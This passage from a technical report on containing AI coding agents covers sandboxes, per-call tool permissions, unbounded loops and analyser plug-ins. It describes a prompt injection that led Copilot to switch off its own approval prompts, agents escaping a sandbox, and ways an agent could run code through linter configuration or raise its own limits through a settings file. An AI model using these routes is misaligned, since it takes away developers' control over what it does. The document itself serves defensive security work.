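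Refusals can also waste money. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The agent may then keep making attempts that can't succeed. The limit of 50 calls in the running example would end such a run.

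### What an operating system can enforce

A checker that reads only a command's text can miss actions that the operating system detects when the program attempts them. The security practitioner joe-b-security demonstrates this on a Mac in *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*. In one test, the agent ran a script that tried to open a system file containing account data. The command checker had only the name of an ordinary script to examine, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocked the attempt to open the file. In another test, a line of Python tried to open a network connection. The network checker missed it because it looked only for known download commands, but the kernel blocked the connection.

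The Mac's built-in mechanism has gaps of its own:

| Restriction | Could joe-b-security enforce it on macOS? |
|---|---|
| No reading or writing of listed files | Yes |
| No outgoing network connections | Yes |
| Connections only to named websites | No |
| A maximum amount of processor time | Yes |
| A maximum amount of memory | No |
| A maximum number of processes for one program | No |

Linux has mechanisms for the three restrictions that failed on the Mac. A developer can also control access to websites by routing all network traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination. Codex includes a proxy, but it is off by default and works only if the developer has already allowed network access.

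The Mac sandbox in these tests blocked only the items on a list, so a sensitive file missing from that list would stay readable. joe-b-security first tried to block everything except what was needed, but found that listing every file Python needs would take too much work. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the agent's own tools for reading and saving files bypass it.

A limit on processor time would be useful in the running example, because a crafted file could make the type-checker run forever. A token cap can't stop that, since no model call is in progress. When joe-b-security had the agent run an endless loop, the kernel stopped it after about two seconds of processor time, but the model's output wrongly attributed the stop to a 30-second timeout. A self-improving agent might save that mistake as a lesson for later runs, so the runtime should record the real cause. joe-b-security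 ran only four demonstrations with one small model, which show that the mechanism works but not how well it would resist a determined attack.

When Codex runs inside a Docker container, the host may block operating-system features that its Linux sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises developers to turn off the sandbox and rely on the container. A malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including Codex's login details.

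### A separate kernel for the agent

A program in an ordinary sandbox shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for Macs that gives the agent a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. A hostile program would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the Mac. Prasakis assumes that the agent may turn hostile and have full control inside the virtual machine.

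SideKernel keeps login details for the model service outside the virtual machine. A program on the Mac adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent doesn't hold them after the first login. A switch can cut off all network traffic except to Anthropic's model service, and the user must approve turning the network back on.

SideKernel shares the current folder with the agent, so the virtual machine does not protect the project itself. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything in that folder. SideKernel also doesn't prevent deferred execution, because a script saved in the shared folder runs outside the virtual machine if someone starts it on the Mac. A maintainer would need to give the agent write access only to the proposals folder and a read-only copy of everything else.

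Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes on 23 features, such as copying files and keeping installed software. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19. These features make a sandbox easier to use, which matters if people would otherwise go without one, but the count doesn't measure resistance to attack. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Isolation can also fail for experienced developers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

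Many users run no separate sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 were using an isolated environment and 35 had never used one. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects isolation to be less common among users in general. Seven of the 35 considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient, so some of the 35 may still have had protection. The most common reason for not using a separate one was never having considered it, and how much protection such users get depends on the product's defaults.

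### Leaks through two permitted tools

A sandbox checks actions one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from combining two permitted ones. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a developer who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The copied file contains a secret key to an online service, so publishing the project would make the key public. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with the model Claude Haiku 4.5.

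Adam and colleagues built a prototype that sets permissions for each tool call, because cutting off the network would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from publishing anything. Static analysis of a tool's code finds every effect it could have, such as writing a file or sending data. The tool's developer wraps each effect in its own small sandbox, and the analysis checks that none has been left out. Before each call, a program on the user's side sends the current rules. After the agent has copied a secret key, for example, the rules can hide that file from the publishing tool while still letting it publish the rest of the project.

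One study compared four kinds of protection in three situations: a leaked key, an agent saving a file in the wrong folder, and a file tool secretly reporting its use to an outside server. Each situation also had a legitimate version.

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 | Legitimate versions allowed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 1 | 2 |
| Static analysis alone | 3 | 2 |
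| Static analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 | 3 |

Static analysis alone caught every harmful version but also blocked a legitimate file. It could establish that the tool might write anywhere, but not where a particular call would write. Rice's theorem leads us to expect such false positives from cautious approximation.

The perfect score in the last row comes from replaying recorded sessions of three situations that the researchers designed. The prototype also received correct rules for each call, including whether a file was sensitive, which someone or something would have to work out in practice. Tool developers would have to add the small sandboxes to their code. The analysis works on Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python.

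In the running example, hiding a password file after the agent had read it would not protect the password, because the agent could still copy it from the conversation into a proposal. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available only while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

### Loops that no limit covers

An agent's loop of model calls and tool calls may run for a very long time if only the model's decision to stop can end it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for such loops without running the agent.

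A simple search for loops in the code would miss many of them. Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that handles the model calls and tools, and the framework may create the loop. For example, a developer may connect a model to a tool and the tool back to the model without writing a loop at all. IAL-Scan therefore works in several steps:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits, whichever of eight frameworks the project uses.
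2. It draws these as a graph, including the connections that the framework makes.
3. It looks for cycles in the graph that the agent can reach and that call a model or tool, or add to stored text, on each pass.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A condition such as "stop when the model asks for no more tools" doesn't count, because the model might always ask for another.
5. A language model removes likely false alarms, and people review what remains.

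Hou and colleagues examined 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, with more than 33 million lines of Python. The static steps found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects. The language model reduced these to 74, and reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of those examined. The true number is higher, because the researchers found seven more when they checked the results of other methods. Reviewers confirmed a cycle if they read the code and found no effective limit, whether or not anyone had received a huge bill.

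The most common kind of loop, with 17 cases, retried after an error without a maximum number of attempts. Another 16 cases kept carrying out tool requests for as long as the model made them. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for a real one to the conversation and calls the model again. It sets no limit on attempts, and each one makes the conversation longer. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up the cost of model calls.

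Some of the projects did set a limit, but in the wrong place. If an agent may take at most ten turns but another part of the program keeps restarting it, the total number of turns is unlimited. Hou and colleagues don't discuss caps on tokens per call, but their reasoning applies to them, since such a cap limits each pass through the loop but not the number of passes. A loop that called the model every 30 seconds would make 2,880 calls a day. With a cap of 4,000 output tokens per call and the price used earlier, the output could cost $230 a day, before input charges.

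A token cap can keep a loop going. The LiteRAG project asks a model for a plan and asks again if its program can't read the reply. If the cap were too low for a complete plan, every reply would be cut off and the program would keep retrying.

The running example is safe from such loops within a run because its runtime counts every call, including retries. A limit in the scaffold would be weaker because a later edit might move the loop outside the limit. Hou and colleagues want frameworks to enforce default budgets where the loop arises instead of offering them as optional settings.

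IAL-Scan's method would suit an agent that can't run code. Its static steps took about four seconds per project and gave identical results in three repeated trials. The maintainers could run a similar analyser on each proposed change to the scaffold and reject any that adds a loop without a limit. They would have to tolerate some false alarms, since all six findings that the reviewers rejected were real loops whose limits IAL-Scan had missed. Codex, a coding agent asked to look for the same loops, found 50 of the 68, used more than 30 times as many tokens and failed to finish in 75 of the 264 projects.

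### An analyser that ran project code

Hou and colleagues can give a rate because they searched thousands of projects. A report of a single failure shows that the failure is possible and often explains the cause, but it can't give a rate, because nobody publishes a report each time a limit works. Researchers also look hardest at popular products, so a large number of reports may mean that a product is widely used or closely studied, not that it is unusually weak. Two reports from 2025 are still useful here because each concerns an assumption behind the cautious design.

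The first assumption, that an analyser only examines code, is false for many linters and type-checkers. They can load plug-ins, which are programs, and a project's own configuration file may specify which ones to load. CodeRabbit, a service that reviews proposed code changes, used RuboCop, a linter for the Ruby language. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found that RuboCop would load Ruby code named in the configuration of the project under review. A customer who submitted a change could therefore run code on CodeRabbit's servers.

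CodeRabbit was running the linter RuboCop outside its sandbox, on servers that held the keys to its customers' projects. Kudelski Security reported in August 2025 that an attacker could have changed about a million repositories. CodeRabbit turned RuboCop off, replaced the exposed keys and moved the linter into a sandbox.

The agent in the running example could break the no-execution rule in the same way. Many linters look for a configuration file in the same folder as the code they check. The agent is allowed to save any kind of file in the proposals folder, so it could save a configuration file and a plug-in there. The next time it used the linter to check that folder, the linter might run the plug-in. This would happen during the agent's own run, before any reviewer or nightly job had handled the files, and every file would be somewhere the agent was allowed to save it.

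The runtime can prevent this by giving each analyser a fixed configuration from outside the proposals folder and turning off plug-ins that come from the project. It should also run the analysers in a sandbox without network access or secrets, in case one loads code some other way. The maintainers should repeat this check whenever they add or update an analyser, because a new version may load files that the old one ignored.

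### An assistant that could change its own settings

The cautious design also assumes that the agent can't edit the file that sets its limits. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could edit such a file in the editor Visual Studio Code. Copilot could change project files without asking, including the file of editor settings, and one of those settings turned off the approval requests that normally came before a command. Text planted in a source file could therefore lead Copilot to turn off the requests and then run commands on the developer's computer.

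The approval system worked as intended, but storing its setting where the assistant could write was a mistake, because permission to edit files then amounted to permission to run commands. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released a fix in August 2025, and Copilot now asks the user before it edits such settings files.

Codex and Claude Code both protect their own settings folders, but not equally well. In its default mode, Codex has the operating system make the folder read-only. In auto mode, Claude Code sends each attempted write to the classifier, which could make a mistake. Anthropic says that Claude Code's bypass mode skips the approval prompt even for these folders, and recommends using that mode only inside a container or virtual machine where the agent can't cause damage.

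In the running example, the agent can't edit the file that sets its 4,000-token cap, but it can write to the proposals folder. The runtime must therefore ignore any settings file in that folder, or the agent could raise its own cap by saving one there.
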